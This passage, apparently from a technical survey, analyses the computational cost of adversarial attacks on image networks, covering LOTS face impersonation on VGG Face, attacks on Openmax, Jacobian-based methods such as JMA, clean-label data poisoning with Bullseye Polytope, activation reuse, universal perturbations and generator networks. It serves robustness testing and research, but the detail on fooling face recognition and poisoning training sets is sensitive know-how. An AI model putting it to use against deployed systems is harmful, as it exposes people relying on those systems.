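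This example favours LOTS because the first pixel lands exactly on its target. Suppose instead that the target features are (4.5, 0.8), which puts the first pixel's target at 0.45. Steps of 0.1 move that pixel back and forth between 0.4 and 0.5, and its gradient stays at a size of 5. LOTS scales every step by this gradient, so the second pixel closes only 2% of its remaining gap per step. LOTS then needs 118 steps to cut the second pixel's error to a tenth of its initial value, while signed steps need eight. Smaller steps do not generally help, because the oscillation and the largest gradient component both shrink with the step size. The second pixel still closes about 2% of its gap per step, which is roughly the rate of plain gradient descent with its largest stable step.

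A perturbation bound can cause a similar delay. With delta at 0.4, the first pixel reaches its limit after four steps, but its gradient is still −10 and still determines the size of the second pixel's steps. LOTS with simple clipping takes 72 steps to reach the best permitted point, (0.4, 0.4), which signed steps reach in four. Scaling by the largest component among only the pixels that can still move reduces the 72 steps to eight. A tester who adds a bound to LOTS should probably make this change.

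### Impersonating 2,622 people

Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on the VGG Face network, a classifier trained to recognise 2,622 people. They took photographs of twelve people, six from the dataset and six from outside it, and tried to make the network identify each as every other person in the dataset. Each face from the dataset therefore had 2,621 targets and each face from outside had 2,622, for a total of 31,458 attempts per kind of attack. They stopped every search at 500 steps, partly to limit computation and partly because, in their experience, longer searches made highly visible changes.

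Each target was a template made by averaging the features of up to 50 photographs of one person. Rozsa and colleagues took these features from FC7 before the rectifier, where values can be negative, so the templates did not have the surplus of active units that comes from averaging rectified features.

The acceptance thresholds came from comparing 130,233 other photographs with every template, which gave about 341 million comparisons between different people. A Euclidean threshold of 630.46 and the cosine threshold of 0.1544 each let one in a thousand of these comparisons pass.

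A face attack may meet these thresholds without closely matching the template's features. A cosine distance of 0.1544 is an angle of about 32 degrees. If a source's features start at right angles to the template, and all vectors are scaled to length one, the search can stop at a distance ratio of 0.39. Sabour and colleagues' searches reached an average ratio of 0.12 at FC7 of Caffenet, though the networks and pictures differ.

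The PASS column averages the results for the six faces from outside the dataset.

| System under attack | Target of the search | Success | Mean PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full classifier | output of 1 for the wanted person, 0 for the rest | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| Full classifier | face template at FC7 | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance to template | face template at FC7 | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance to template | face template at FC7 | 100% | 0.992 |

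Against the full classifier, the attack failed for between 41 and 45 target people per source face, and these were largely the same people for every source. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that these people are hard for the network to recognise in general. The searches against the other two systems came within the threshold for every template, so a feature match close enough to pass a threshold may not change the classifier's label.

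Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems using deep features are easier to attack than the full classifier. The differences in PASS are small but statistically clear over so many attempts. The result depends on the thresholds, though, and a system that admitted only one impostor in a million would require a closer match. Rozsa and colleagues expect LOTS to succeed at stricter thresholds too, but they leave open whether the changes would still be hard to see.

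### What LOTS could save over L-BFGS

The paper says that LOTS can be used efficiently, but it reports no running time, average number of steps or comparison with L-BFGS. It caps LOTS at 500 steps, the same limit that Sabour and colleagues set on iterations. If every run reached the cap, one kind of attack on all the faces would take 15.7 million gradient evaluations, compared with an estimated 10 million for Sabour and colleagues' searches at FC7.

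Some of the saving must come from LOTS's simpler step, which always uses one gradient evaluation, whereas L-BFGS sometimes needs more for its line search. A full LOTS run therefore takes 500 gradient evaluations, or the equivalent of 750 with the stopping test, compared with an estimated 500 to 1,000 for L-BFGS. These ranges overlap, so avoiding the line search can't account for a large saving.

For an image of Caffenet's size, LOTS performs about 155,000 divisions per step, roughly 300 times fewer operations than the 47 million estimated for L-BFGS-B. The optimiser accounts for only 3% of the arithmetic, so the simpler update can save no more than that. LOTS is also easy to batch, because each image needs only its own largest gradient component, and batching could save more time than the simpler update does.

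Stopping at the threshold may save even more computation. Since the largest possible change grows by one level per step, the high PASS scores suggest that many searches ended well before the cap. But L-BFGS could use the same stopping test, so this saving comes from accepting a looser match rather than from the optimiser.

LOTS may also need more steps, because it does not estimate curvature. In the two-pixel problem, L-BFGS found the exact answer with five gradient evaluations, while LOTS needed 13 to get close. The arithmetic shows that a LOTS step takes less computation than an L-BFGS iteration with a line search, but these experiments do not show that LOTS takes less computation to complete a match.

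### Choosing a target that Openmax accepts

A classifier with a softmax layer, which turns class scores into probabilities, must assign every image to a known class. Openmax replaces this layer and can also label an image "unknown". It compares the image's class scores with the mean scores of correctly classified training images from each class. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used LOTS to test whether Openmax makes a network harder to fool. There, LOTS stands for "logits optimized targeting system", where logits are the class scores.

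They attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using two kinds of target. One was an artificial vector with 100 for the wanted class and −100 for all the others. The other was the mean score vector that Openmax uses for the wanted class. The source images included eight ordinary photographs, and each search ran for up to 500 steps.

Against the ordinary softmax layer, both targets succeeded in more than 99% of attempts on average over the eight photographs. Against Openmax, the artificial target succeeded in 81% of attempts, and in only 64.5% for a photograph of a marmot. The mean score vector succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. Over all twelve sources, which also included abstract patterns and random noise, Rozsa and colleagues found no significant difference between softmax and Openmax when they used the mean vectors.

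The artificial target uses an extreme score, which is enough to make the target class rank first but can leave the score vector unlike those of real images. Openmax can detect this difference, but it can't rely on it when an image's scores resemble the class mean. An evaluation that tried only the artificial target would therefore have overestimated Openmax's protection. JMA, a later method that uses the Jacobian, also differs from LOTS in how it chooses the target.

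These searches stopped as soon as the network gave the intended label, whatever its confidence. In one example, Openmax recognised a stingray with 92.2% confidence and classified the altered picture as a goldfish with 28.9%. As with the face thresholds, a success is weak evidence that the final scores were close to the target.

### Reusing the changes as an explanation

FAME, Zhang and Günther's method for explaining a network's decisions, uses the LOTS update with a step of 1/255 on inputs from 0 to 1. It needs the raw gradient because its maps show how much each pixel changed. If the steps used only the gradient's sign, a pixel with a small gradient of constant sign would change as much as one with a large gradient.

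To find the differences between two faces, FAME matches features by raising the cosine similarity of the faces' embeddings. To explain a classification, it instead lowers the score of the predicted class. Zhang and Günther also lowered the activations at single positions in a network's last convolutional layer to see which pixels each position depends on. In deeper face networks, positions at the top of the layer depended on the centre of the face. Popular explanation methods such as Grad-CAM stretch the layer's map over the image as if each position depended only on the pixels beneath it, so their maps can highlight the wrong area.

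Zhang and Günther tested the maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by removing the pixels that each method ranked highest and measuring the damage to the network's predictions. With 10% of the pixels removed, FAME scored 0.425 and the best competing method scored 0.267 (higher is better). With 50% removed, FAME scored slightly lower, at 2.17 against 2.29.

Zhang and Günther also timed the methods, running them all sequentially, so the times don't include any gain from batching. LOTS with 500 iterations took 2,116 seconds to explain 700 pairs of faces, or about 3 seconds per pair. Grad-CAM took 366 seconds, and FGGB, which computes a separate gradient for each component of the embedding, took 9,559. The comparison did not include L-BFGS.

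FAME probably doesn't need all 500 iterations. In Zhang and Günther's examples, the maps stabilised between roughly 75 and 200 iterations and changed little after 300. Stopping at 200 would save 60% of the gradient evaluations. However, they judged stability by eye, and a blurred map of where pixels change can stabilise long before the features match a guide.

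## Using the Jacobian to need fewer steps

Signed steps, Adam and LOTS all use the gradient, which adds up a pixel's effects on all the features into one number. The Jacobian, J, is the table of derivatives used in the linearised search. It keeps those effects separate, with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. In the two-pixel problem, where the features are (10·x₁, x₂), its rows are (10, 0) and (0, 1).

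### The Gauss-Newton step

Let r be the target features minus the current ones. The Gauss-Newton method treats the network as linear near the current image, so that a change p to the image moves the features by J p, and looks for a p with J p = r. An image usually has more pixel values than the layer has features, so many changes would work. Any of them is the sum of a combination of J's rows, Jᵀz, and a part at right angles to every row. The right-angled part has no effect on the features and only makes the change longer. The shortest solution is therefore Jᵀz with J Jᵀz = r, or

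p = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ r

At the start of the two-pixel problem, r is (5, 0.8) and J Jᵀ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Dividing r by these entries gives (0.05, 0.8), and multiplying by Jᵀ gives (0.5, 0.8), which is the exact answer after one step. Signed steps took eight and LOTS took 13.

L-BFGS has to estimate curvature from its past steps, whereas Gauss-Newton computes it from J. The Hessian of half the squared distance is JᵀJ plus a term containing the second derivatives of the features, and Gauss-Newton drops that term. In a network of linear layers and rectifiers, this term is zero almost everywhere, so JᵀJ is the exact Hessian until a unit switches on or off.

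On a real network, many units do switch. Sabour and colleagues' linearised search, which is a Gauss-Newton step that respects the pixel bound, left at least 80% of the original distance. A tester therefore has to take shorter steps and recompute J after each one. Inactive rectified units also produce rows of zeros in J, so J Jᵀ has no inverse. The usual remedy, the Levenberg-Marquardt method, adds a small number to each diagonal entry of J Jᵀ. Matching the features before the rectifier, as Rozsa and colleagues did with faces, avoids the zero rows.

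### Products instead of the whole table

Computing J by backward passes takes one pass per output, according to *Fast automatically differentiable matrix functions and applications in molecular simulations* (2024). Forward-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives from the inputs towards the outputs, takes one pass per input, according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). For FC7 of Caffenet, that means 4,096 backward passes or 154,587 forward ones. J has 633 million entries and takes up about 2.5 GB.

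If a backward pass to the image takes about as much computation as a forward pass, 4,096 backward passes take about as much as 2,000 gradient evaluations. An entire L-BFGS search takes an estimated 500 to 1,000, so one Gauss-Newton step would take more computation than the search it is meant to shorten. At Conv2, the Jacobian would take up 115 GB.

The step needs only products with the Jacobian J, not J itself. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) notes that one forward and one backward pass give the product of any vector with Jᵀ, without computing J. Forward mode similarly gives products with J. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) adds that backward passes need extra memory, which in the worst case grows with the number of operations in the function.

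With these products, the conjugate gradient method can solve J Jᵀz = r. Each iteration takes one product with Jᵀ and one with J, which together require about as much computation as one gradient evaluation. The two-pixel problem takes two iterations. At FC7, an exact solution could take 4,096, though a tester would stop much earlier. A search with five Gauss-Newton steps would have to average fewer than 100 conjugate gradient iterations per step to stay below 500 gradient evaluations. Whether it could do that at a real feature layer is an open question.

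### Measuring a target by the input change it needs

The Gauss-Newton formula also predicts how far the image must move to reach a given target. For a feature displacement d, the squared length of the change is

‖p‖² = dᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ J Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ d = dᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ d

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, base a targeted attack on this quantity. The quantity's square root is a Mahalanobis distance, in which a displacement is shorter if it lies in a direction in which the data vary more. Here J Jᵀ replaces the data's covariance. It is the covariance the features would have if the network were linear and the pixels varied independently with unit variance.

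In the two-pixel problem, moving the features by (5, 0) gives 25/100 = 0.25, so the input change has a length of 0.5. Moving them by (0, 1) gives 1/1 = 1, so the length is 1. The target at (5, 0) is five times as far away in feature space but needs half the input change.

JMA uses this distance when the target can be any point in a region. Suppose the network assigns the wanted label when the two features add up to at least 5.5. The nearest such point in feature space is (2.75, 2.75), which requires an input change of (0.275, 2.75), of length 2.76. The point with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about (5.45, 0.05), which requires a change of (0.545, 0.054), of length 0.55.

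For a real classifier, the region has one linear limit per competing class, written A d ≤ b. Tondi and colleagues rewrite the search for d as a non-negative least-squares problem, with one unknown λ ≥ 0 per limit. The change to the image is then −JᵀAᵀλ, which avoids inverting J Jᵀ. If the full step produces the wanted label, the algorithm shortens it by binary search. Otherwise it moves a small distance in the same direction and recomputes the Jacobian.

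A tester could also use the distance to choose between guides. J depends only on the source, so one Jacobian is enough to rank every candidate guide before any search begins. The ranking would be rough at a late layer, where the linear approximation is poor. The distance also measures the Euclidean length of the change, while delta limits the largest change to any pixel, so a short change concentrated on a few pixels can exceed delta when a longer one spread over the whole image does not.

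### JMA against LOTS and other attacks

Tondi and colleagues tested JMA mainly on networks whose output is a string of bits. Some of these networks use error-correcting codes, which give each class its own bit pattern. Others detect which of several kinds of object a photograph contains. Each test used 200 images, and an attack counted as a success only if the network's output matched the target exactly.

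For each task, the table shows LOTS, JMA with the smallest step size that Tondi and colleagues report, and whichever other attack had the highest success rate. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a mean squared change of 110 millionths corresponds to about 2.7 levels out of 255. Tondi and colleagues give the formula for a root mean square, but their values are plausible only as mean squares.

| Task | Attack | Success | Mean squared change (millionths) | Updates | Seconds |
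|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, coded classes | JMA | 100% | 110 | 15 | 3.1 |
| | LOTS | 100% | 260 | 39 | 8.6 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 160 | 593 | 340 |
| Traffic signs, coded classes | JMA | 93% | 120 | 58 | 18 |
| | LOTS | 40% | 120 | 395 | 98 |
| | Attack designed for codes | 93% | 190 | 1,089 | 2,313 |
| MNIST, coded classes | JMA | 95% | 3,900 | 49 | 197 |
| | LOTS | 78% | 4,300 | 242 | 600 |
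| | Attack designed for codes | 73% | 6,000 | 1,921 | 2,755 |
| Objects in photographs, 20 labels | JMA | 100% | 2.2 | 30 | 26 |
| | LOTS | 66% | 8.1 | 437 | 268 |
| | Carlini and Wagner, several labels | 100% | 6.3 | 181 | 470 |

JMA is between 3 and 10 times faster than LOTS on these tasks. Six of its updates are binary-search steps, which need no Jacobian. Dividing its running time by the number of remaining updates suggests that a JMA update takes only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as a LOTS update, although the Jacobian for these networks has up to 32 rows. The GPU probably handles so few extra rows with little delay.

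Tondi and colleagues describe JMA as about 64 times faster than the multi-label version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, taking 7.3 seconds instead of 470. But at the step size used for that comparison, JMA changes the images more than Carlini and Wagner's attack does. At a smaller step size, where JMA changes the images less, it takes 15.4 seconds and is about 31 times faster.

JMA has less of an advantage on an ordinary classifier with one output per class. On traffic signs, it succeeded 81% of the time in 7 seconds, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 82% of the time in 1,885 seconds, but JMA's mean squared change was twice as large. JMA also succeeds less often when more labels must change. On the network with 20 object labels, it succeeded 88% of the time when the target differed from the original output in 10 labels. When all 20 had to change, it succeeded 26% of the time and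 took 28 minutes per success.

The comparison with LOTS doesn't show how well the Jacobian works for feature matching. Tondi and colleagues applied both methods to the class scores, not to a hidden layer. LOTS had to approach one point, the average scores of up to 20 or 50 images, while JMA could stop anywhere in the target region. Tondi and colleagues suspect that the average was sometimes an implausible target, because images as different as a crowded street and a football match can carry the same label. With a single guide, there is only one target point, so JMA reduces to the Gauss-Newton step.

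The number of outputs would also be a problem. On a network with 2,000 classes, JMA succeeded on at least 99% of images with 12 to 27 updates, but took 160 to 446 seconds per image. Tondi and colleagues attribute the long times to the larger least-squares problem. A search with one guide would avoid that problem but would still need the Jacobian, and FC7 has twice as many outputs as this network. Tondi and colleagues also found that J occasionally lost full rank in long runs, which made the attack fail.

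### Trust regions

A trust-region method limits each step to a radius within which its approximation of the loss should be accurate, and adjusts the radius as it goes. Yao, Gholami and colleagues applied this to label attacks in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (2018). They lower the gap between the current class's score and another's, then divide the actual change in the gap by the predicted change. They typically increase the radius if this ratio is above 0.9 and reduce it if the ratio is below 0.5.

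They divide each class's score gap by the length of its gradient and choose the class with the smallest result. This quotient is JMA's distance for a single feature. For example, a gap of 5 with a gradient of length 10 needs an input change of 0.5.

The abstract reports a speed-up of up to 37 times over Carlini and Wagner's attack on the VGG-16 network. On ResNet-50, the trust-region attack took 1.02 seconds and Carlini and Wagner's took 27.04, a factor of about 27. On VGG-16, the trust-region attack also made smaller changes to ImageNet photographs on average, at 0.12% of the image's length against 0.16% for Carlini and Wagner's. The largest change it needed for any image was 1.2% with a hand-tuned fixed radius and 3.8% with the adaptive one, against 1.1% for Carlini and Wagner's.

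Yao and colleagues attribute this speed-up to avoiding the extensive parameter tuning that Carlini and Wagner's attack requires. Curvature did not contribute to it. In a network with only ReLU activations, the score gap is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and they leave it out.

Yao and colleagues tested a version with curvature on two networks that use Swish, a smooth activation function. After three iterations on AlexNet, accuracy was 10.73% with curvature and 12.45% without it. After ten, it was 0.44% with curvature and 0.46% without it. They say that using curvature takes significantly more computation, but they don't report running times for it.

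The rule for the radius should carry over to feature matching. In the two-pixel problem, a signed step of 1 is predicted to reduce the loss by 50.8 but reduces it by only 0.3. The ratio of actual to predicted reduction is 0.006, so the radius would shrink. With a signed step of 0.1, the ratio is 0.90. The check takes almost no extra computation because the next gradient evaluation computes the new loss anyway.

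The reason for leaving out curvature in a label attack does not apply to a feature attack. The squared feature distance is curved even when every feature is linear, because its Hessian is then JᵀJ. A trust-region search on features could therefore benefit more from curvature than Yao and colleagues' label attack did, and it could compute that curvature using products with J.

### Krylov subspaces

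Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Hessian–Free Second–Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, use curvature in a label attack without building the Hessian. An early version appeared as *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022). With g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, they approximate H⁻¹g by a combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on. The set of all such combinations is called a Krylov subspace. They estimate each product with one extra gradient evaluation near the current image:

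H v ≈ ( ∇L(x + η v) − ∇L(x) ) / η

Here η is a small number, at most 0.00001 in their recommendation.

Qian and colleagues report that their attack converges in fewer than four iterations, compared with 7 or 20 for PGD. This did not reduce the total computation, because at the accuracy they recommend, each iteration uses 65 to 117 products on CIFAR-10 and 746 to 1,324 on ImageNet. Four iterations would take 260 to 468 gradient evaluations on CIFAR-10 and about 3,000 to 5,300 on ImageNet. Generating examples for the whole CIFAR-10 dataset took an hour longer than with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

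The Krylov attack was stronger in the reported tests. On a ResNet-18 trained with PGD examples from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 55.4% under PGD, 48.7% under AutoAttack and 40.3% under the Krylov attack.

For feature matching, a tester could replace H with JᵀJ. Qian and colleagues use GMRES, which can handle matrices that are not symmetric but stores another vector with every product. Because JᵀJ is symmetric and never has negative curvature, the conjugate gradient method would work with only a few stored vectors. Vinyals and Povey (2011), in *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning*, had already used the Gauss-Newton matrix in a Krylov subspace, but to train networks. They complained mainly about the memory needed to store the vectors that span the subspace. This hardly matters for images, because a few dozen vectors take about as little memory as the pairs that L-BFGS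 stores.

### A simpler feature target in data poisoning

Choosing the target by optimisation can also take more time than the rest of the search. In clean-label data poisoning, an attacker adds slightly altered but correctly labelled pictures to a training set so that the trained network misclassifies one target picture. The earliest version, Feature Collision, creates a feature adversary by giving an altered picture the same features as the target picture. A later attack, Convex Polytope, alters several pictures so that a weighted average of their features matches the target picture's, and recomputes the best weights at every iteration.

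Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, give all k pictures the same fixed weight instead. With t for the target picture, and leaving out a scaling factor, the loss on each substitute network is

‖ φ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φ(xⱼ) ‖²

In measurements with five pictures and 18 substitute networks, Convex Polytope took about 17 GPU-hours, including about 15 for the weight search. The table compares the running times in minutes. To make the result work better on other networks, some runs of Bullseye Polytope averaged the features over three random draws of dropout, which switches off random units.

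| Setting | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final classifier is retrained, 5 pictures | 1,002 | 47 | 21 times |
| Same, three dropout draws | 1,002 | 88 | 11 times |
| Whole network is retrained, 5 pictures | 1,180 | 15 | 79 times |
| Same, three dropout draws | 1,180 | 98 | 12 times |
| Only the final classifier is retrained, 10 pictures, 800 iterations | 603 | 7 | 86 times |

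The abstract's factor of 12 is correct for the version with three draws. The text also says that Convex Polytope is 36 times slower when the whole network is retrained, but that figure matches neither of the paper's own times for that setting. The weight search alone doesn't explain a factor as large as 21, because removing 15 of 17 hours should leave about two hours, not 47 minutes. Aghakhani and colleagues don't account for the difference.

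Both attacks ran for the same number of iterations in each comparison, so the saving came from less work per iteration. With three dropout draws, the simpler target also raised the success rate by 7.44 percentage points on average when only the classifier was retrained, and by 26.75 points when the whole network was. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights, which avoid the weight search too. Success generally fell as the weights became less equal, so much of the higher success rate comes from placing the target at the centre of the altered pictures' features, while the speed comes from fixing the weights.

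## Sharing work between steps and between images

Bullseye Polytope saved time by doing less work in each iteration. A feature search can similarly skip layers that the loss doesn't need, or reuse activations that have barely changed since the last step. A tester who needs many examples can also do most of the computation once, before the first image arrives.

### Stopping at the matched layer

A search that matches layer k needs only the layers up to k. Judging by the sizes of Caffenet's layers, a search needs about 45% of the full network's multiplications at Conv2, 66% at Conv3, 92% at Pool5 and 99% at FC7. The saving is largest at early layers, where Sabour and colleagues got the worst matches.

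Some code misses even this saving. A common way to read features in PyTorch is to attach a hook, a function that records one layer's output, and then call the whole model. The forward pass then unnecessarily continues through the upper layers to the class scores. The backward pass automatically skips those layers because the loss doesn't depend on them.

Stopping early saves much more computation when the matched features come from one small part of a large system. Many image generators, like the video generators that Anti-I2V attacks, combine an encoder with a much larger denoiser. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) reports running times for several methods that alter artists' pictures to prevent generators from learning to imitate them. On an A100 GPU, PhotoGuard, which only matches features in the encoder, took 7 seconds per picture, while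 AdvDM, which attacks the denoiser, took 35. Skipping the denoiser may not explain the whole difference, since the methods may also differ in other ways, such as their number of steps. Anti-I2V can't skip the denoiser because it matches features there as well.

### Reusing activations from the previous step

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, looked for repeated work in the layers that a search does have to run. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each layer's input activations a changed from one step to the next:

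‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖

In an ordinarily trained network, the change at layer 17 was 47% after the first step and 16% two steps later, and then settled at 9% to 10%. At layer 1 it was about 1% throughout. In an adversarially trained network, the change was below 10% at every layer after the first step and at most 1% from the fifth step on.

Their method, Spiking-PGD, compares this ratio with a threshold ρ at every convolutional or fully connected layer. The layer computes its output as usual if the ratio is at least ρ, and otherwise reuses its output from the previous step. The published listing also calls for reuse in the first step, when no earlier output exists, so an implementation needs to run every layer once at the start.

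When a layer's stored output is reused, it has no recorded connection to the layer's current input, so automatic differentiation returns a gradient of zero and the image gets no useful update through that layer. Hou and colleagues fix this by multiplying the gradient at the reused output by the layer's transposed weights, as an ordinary backward pass would. This multiplication adds no error of its own, because the derivative of a linear layer does not depend on its input. The only error comes from the layers above, which used an old value. In their tests, this fix made the attack considerably stronger, especially at low budgets.

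The repair also limits the method's savings to the forward pass. If the two passes take about equally long, as estimated earlier for searches that change only the image, reuse can remove at most half the work of a gradient evaluation. Reusing gradients as well would be risky. Hou and colleagues found that the gradient at the last layer of the ordinary network changed by 77% after the first step and still by 74% after the tenth, although they write that gradients also become highly similar after a few steps.

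In a pure chain, skipping one layer also skips every layer above it. The next layer receives the same input as before, so its ratio is zero and it also returns its old output. If this happens at layer 1, the whole forward pass repeats the previous result, and the image moves another step along an old gradient.

Reusing an old gradient may do little harm in a label attack, but it can ruin a feature match by making pixels overshoot. The two-pixel problem shows this with signed steps of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.22, which is far higher than a real search would use. Both pixels rise together, so the ratio is 1, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. At (0.5, 0.5) it falls to 1/5, below the threshold, so the search reuses the features from (0.4, 0.4), where both pixels still had to go up. The ratio keeps falling, so the search never recomputes the features, and both pixels rise to the bound at (1, 1). The loss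 there is almost as high as at the start, whereas the same search without reuse brought it to zero.

This happens because the rule compares each input with the previous step's, so many small changes can add up without crossing the threshold. Comparing it with the input at the last real computation would fix this. The search would then recompute at (0.6, 0.6) and turn the first pixel back.

Hou and colleagues tested only label attacks. For images, they used 20 full steps as the reference budget and plotted accuracy under attack against the share of operations used, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They did not list success rates for each budget. Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy further than PGD and two similar attacks with fewer steps at every budget, and its lead was largest at small budgets. It also saved more computation at a pixel bound of 2/255 than at 8/255, because smaller perturbations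 change the activations less.

The paper reports numerical results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Some runs kept the threshold constant, and others lowered it from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs at a rate set by λ.

| Threshold during training | Operations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 100% | 80.2% | 48.8% |
| Constant, 0.02 | 64.7% | 80.0% | 48.6% |
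| Constant, 0.025 | 45.2% | 80.5% | 48.8% |
| Constant, 0.03 | 32.1% | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| Constant, 0.05 | 14.3% | 86.5% | 37.6% |
| Falling, λ = 3 | 55.7% | 81.1% | 48.9% |
| Falling, λ = 2 | 44.1% | 82.3% | 47.5% |
| Falling, λ = 1 | 28.4% | 85.3% | 43.7% |

According to the abstract, performance is comparable with 30% of the original budget. The computation used for λ = 2 is given as under 30% in the text but 44% in the table. The runs near 30% lost between 3 and 5 points of accuracy under attack, so the measurements support a saving of roughly half rather than 70%.

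Even that half may overstate the saving. Hou and colleagues count operations rather than seconds, and don't say whether the count includes the backward pass. If it covers only the forward pass, a run listed at 44% would have done about 72% of the arithmetic. The 14.3% in the table is one seventh, which would fit seven-step attacks that ran the forward pass once and reused its result six times.

### One perturbation for many sources

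Reuse within a run still requires a separate search for each image. A universal perturbation removes the search by adding the same change v to every source. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* credits the idea to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who used it for ordinary adversarial attacks. For feature matching with one fixed guide, the problem is

minimise the average over sources s of ‖φₖ(s + v) − φₖ(g)‖², subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ δ

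Once v is ready, each new example takes a single addition.

The match is worse because different sources need different changes. Suppose the network is linear, so that v moves every source's features by the same amount. The best v then moves the mean of the source features onto the guide's, and the average squared distance that remains is

(1/m) Σᵢ ‖φₖ(sᵢ) − φ̄‖²

where m is the number of sources and φ̄ is their mean feature vector. This is the variance of the source features, and no optimiser can reduce it. In the two-pixel problem, a source at (0, 0) needs the change (0.5, 0.8) and a source at (0.2, 0) needs (0.3, 0.8). The best shared change is (0.4, 0.8), which leaves the first feature wrong by 1 for both and gives distance ratios of 0.20 and 0.32. A real network isn't linear, so a strong perturbation can sometimes drown out the differences between sources, but similar sources should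 still be easier to serve together.

FastProtect, the protection paper's method, uses this fact. It matches pictures to a patterned guide in the generator's encoder. Its developers first compared a universal perturbation with running PGD separately on each picture. They fine-tuned the generator on the protected pictures and used FID to measure how far its output had moved from a faithful imitation (higher means better protection). When the changes were almost equally visible, running PGD on each picture scored 227.6 and the universal perturbation scored 207.6.

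To recover what was lost, they sorted the training pictures into four groups by their encoder features and trained one perturbation for each group, plus a global one for all. A new picture passes through the encoder once and receives the global perturbation and the one for the nearest group. They then added four of the encoder's intermediate layers to the loss function, alongside its output, and had the method choose among three guides with little, medium or much repetition in their pattern.

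| Protection | FID |
|---|---|
| Separate search for each picture (PhotoGuard) | 227.6 |
| One universal perturbation | 207.6 |
| Four perturbations, averaged | 214.5 |
| Four perturbations, chosen by picture | 225.9 |
| Same, with intermediate layers in the loss | 234.6 |
| Same, with a choice of three guides | 238.8 |

Choosing a perturbation for each picture recovered most of the 20 points, while averaging the four perturbations recovered only 7. The last two rows exceed the separate search because they use a better loss and a better choice of guide. PhotoGuard could match intermediate layers too, so these results don't show that prepared perturbations fit a picture better than a search does.

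FastProtect's preparation loses some protection. At a fixed bound of 8 levels, it scored 308.9 on faces, 348.0 on paintings and 220.3 on cartoons, against 371.1, 377.4 and 227.6 for PhotoGuard, where higher scores mean stronger protection. FastProtect's changes were much less visible, partly because it weakens the perturbation wherever a perceptual model predicts that people would notice it. When the developers adjusted the strengths so that all methods protected about equally, FastProtect's changes were the least visible on objects, faces and cartoons and the second least visible on paintings.

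The preparation took 40,000 Adam steps on batches of 16 pictures, or about 12 hours on one A100. After that, each picture took 0.04 seconds on the GPU, compared with 7 seconds for PhotoGuard, and 2.9 seconds on a CPU, compared with 370. Each set of perturbations has its own bound, so an artist who wants a different strength needs another set.

### Generator networks

A generator network can produce a different perturbation for every input and still needs no search. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, introduced the approach for label attacks. Their generator G takes an image x and returns an altered version. They froze the classifier f and trained G to minimise

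β · distance(G(x), x) + distance(f(G(x)), r)

averaged over many images. The vector r is the classifier's own output for x, with the wanted class raised to 1.5 times the highest value and the whole rescaled to a probability distribution. This keeps the other classes in their original order, so that G doesn't change more than it has to. The backward pass runs from the loss through the frozen classifier into the generator's weights. Afterwards, one forward pass through G produces an adversarial example, with no gradients and no access to f.

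Training a generator on ImageNet took hours, while training the classifier, an Inception-ResNet, took weeks. Baluja and Fischer trained each generator on 6,400 batches of 20 images, which required 128,000 gradient evaluations through the classifier. Only 256 searches of 500 steps each would require as many. This comparison leaves out the generator's own arithmetic and the trial runs used to find good settings.

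Each of Baluja and Fischer's generators could target only one class, and they tried four classes with five designs. The best generators made the classifier output the target class on 83% of images for binoculars, 92% for soccer balls, 91% for volcanoes and 88% for zebras. Results varied a lot between designs. Two designs that added a perturbation instead of redrawing the image succeeded on up to 86% of images for zebras but at most 0.2% for volcanoes. Baluja and Fischer noticed that these two had mostly learned to add nearly the same perturbation to every image, regardless of the input. A generator can therefore turn out to be a computationally intensive way of producing a universal perturbation. A tester can check for this by subtracting each source image from its output and seeing how much the differences vary.

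The examples also depended heavily on the classifier used in training. On handwritten digits, one set of generators fooled the classifier it was trained against 82.5% of the time, and four others between 8% and 29% of the time. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the other two to about 35% and 64%.

Replacing the label term with ‖φₖ(G(x)) − φₖ(g)‖² would turn this into a feature attack, but it would still need one generator per guide. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, removed this limit by giving the guide to the generator. A frozen CLIP encoder turns the guide into 512 numbers, and the generator turns these into a perturbation of at most 16 out of 255. Training adds the perturbation to an unrelated image and checks whether the encoder now places that image near the guide. This needs no labels, because every training image can be a guide. With zᵢ for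 the guide's embedding and zᵢ′ for that of the altered image, both of length one, the loss over a batch of n guides is

−(1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ · zᵢ′ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ′ / τ) ]

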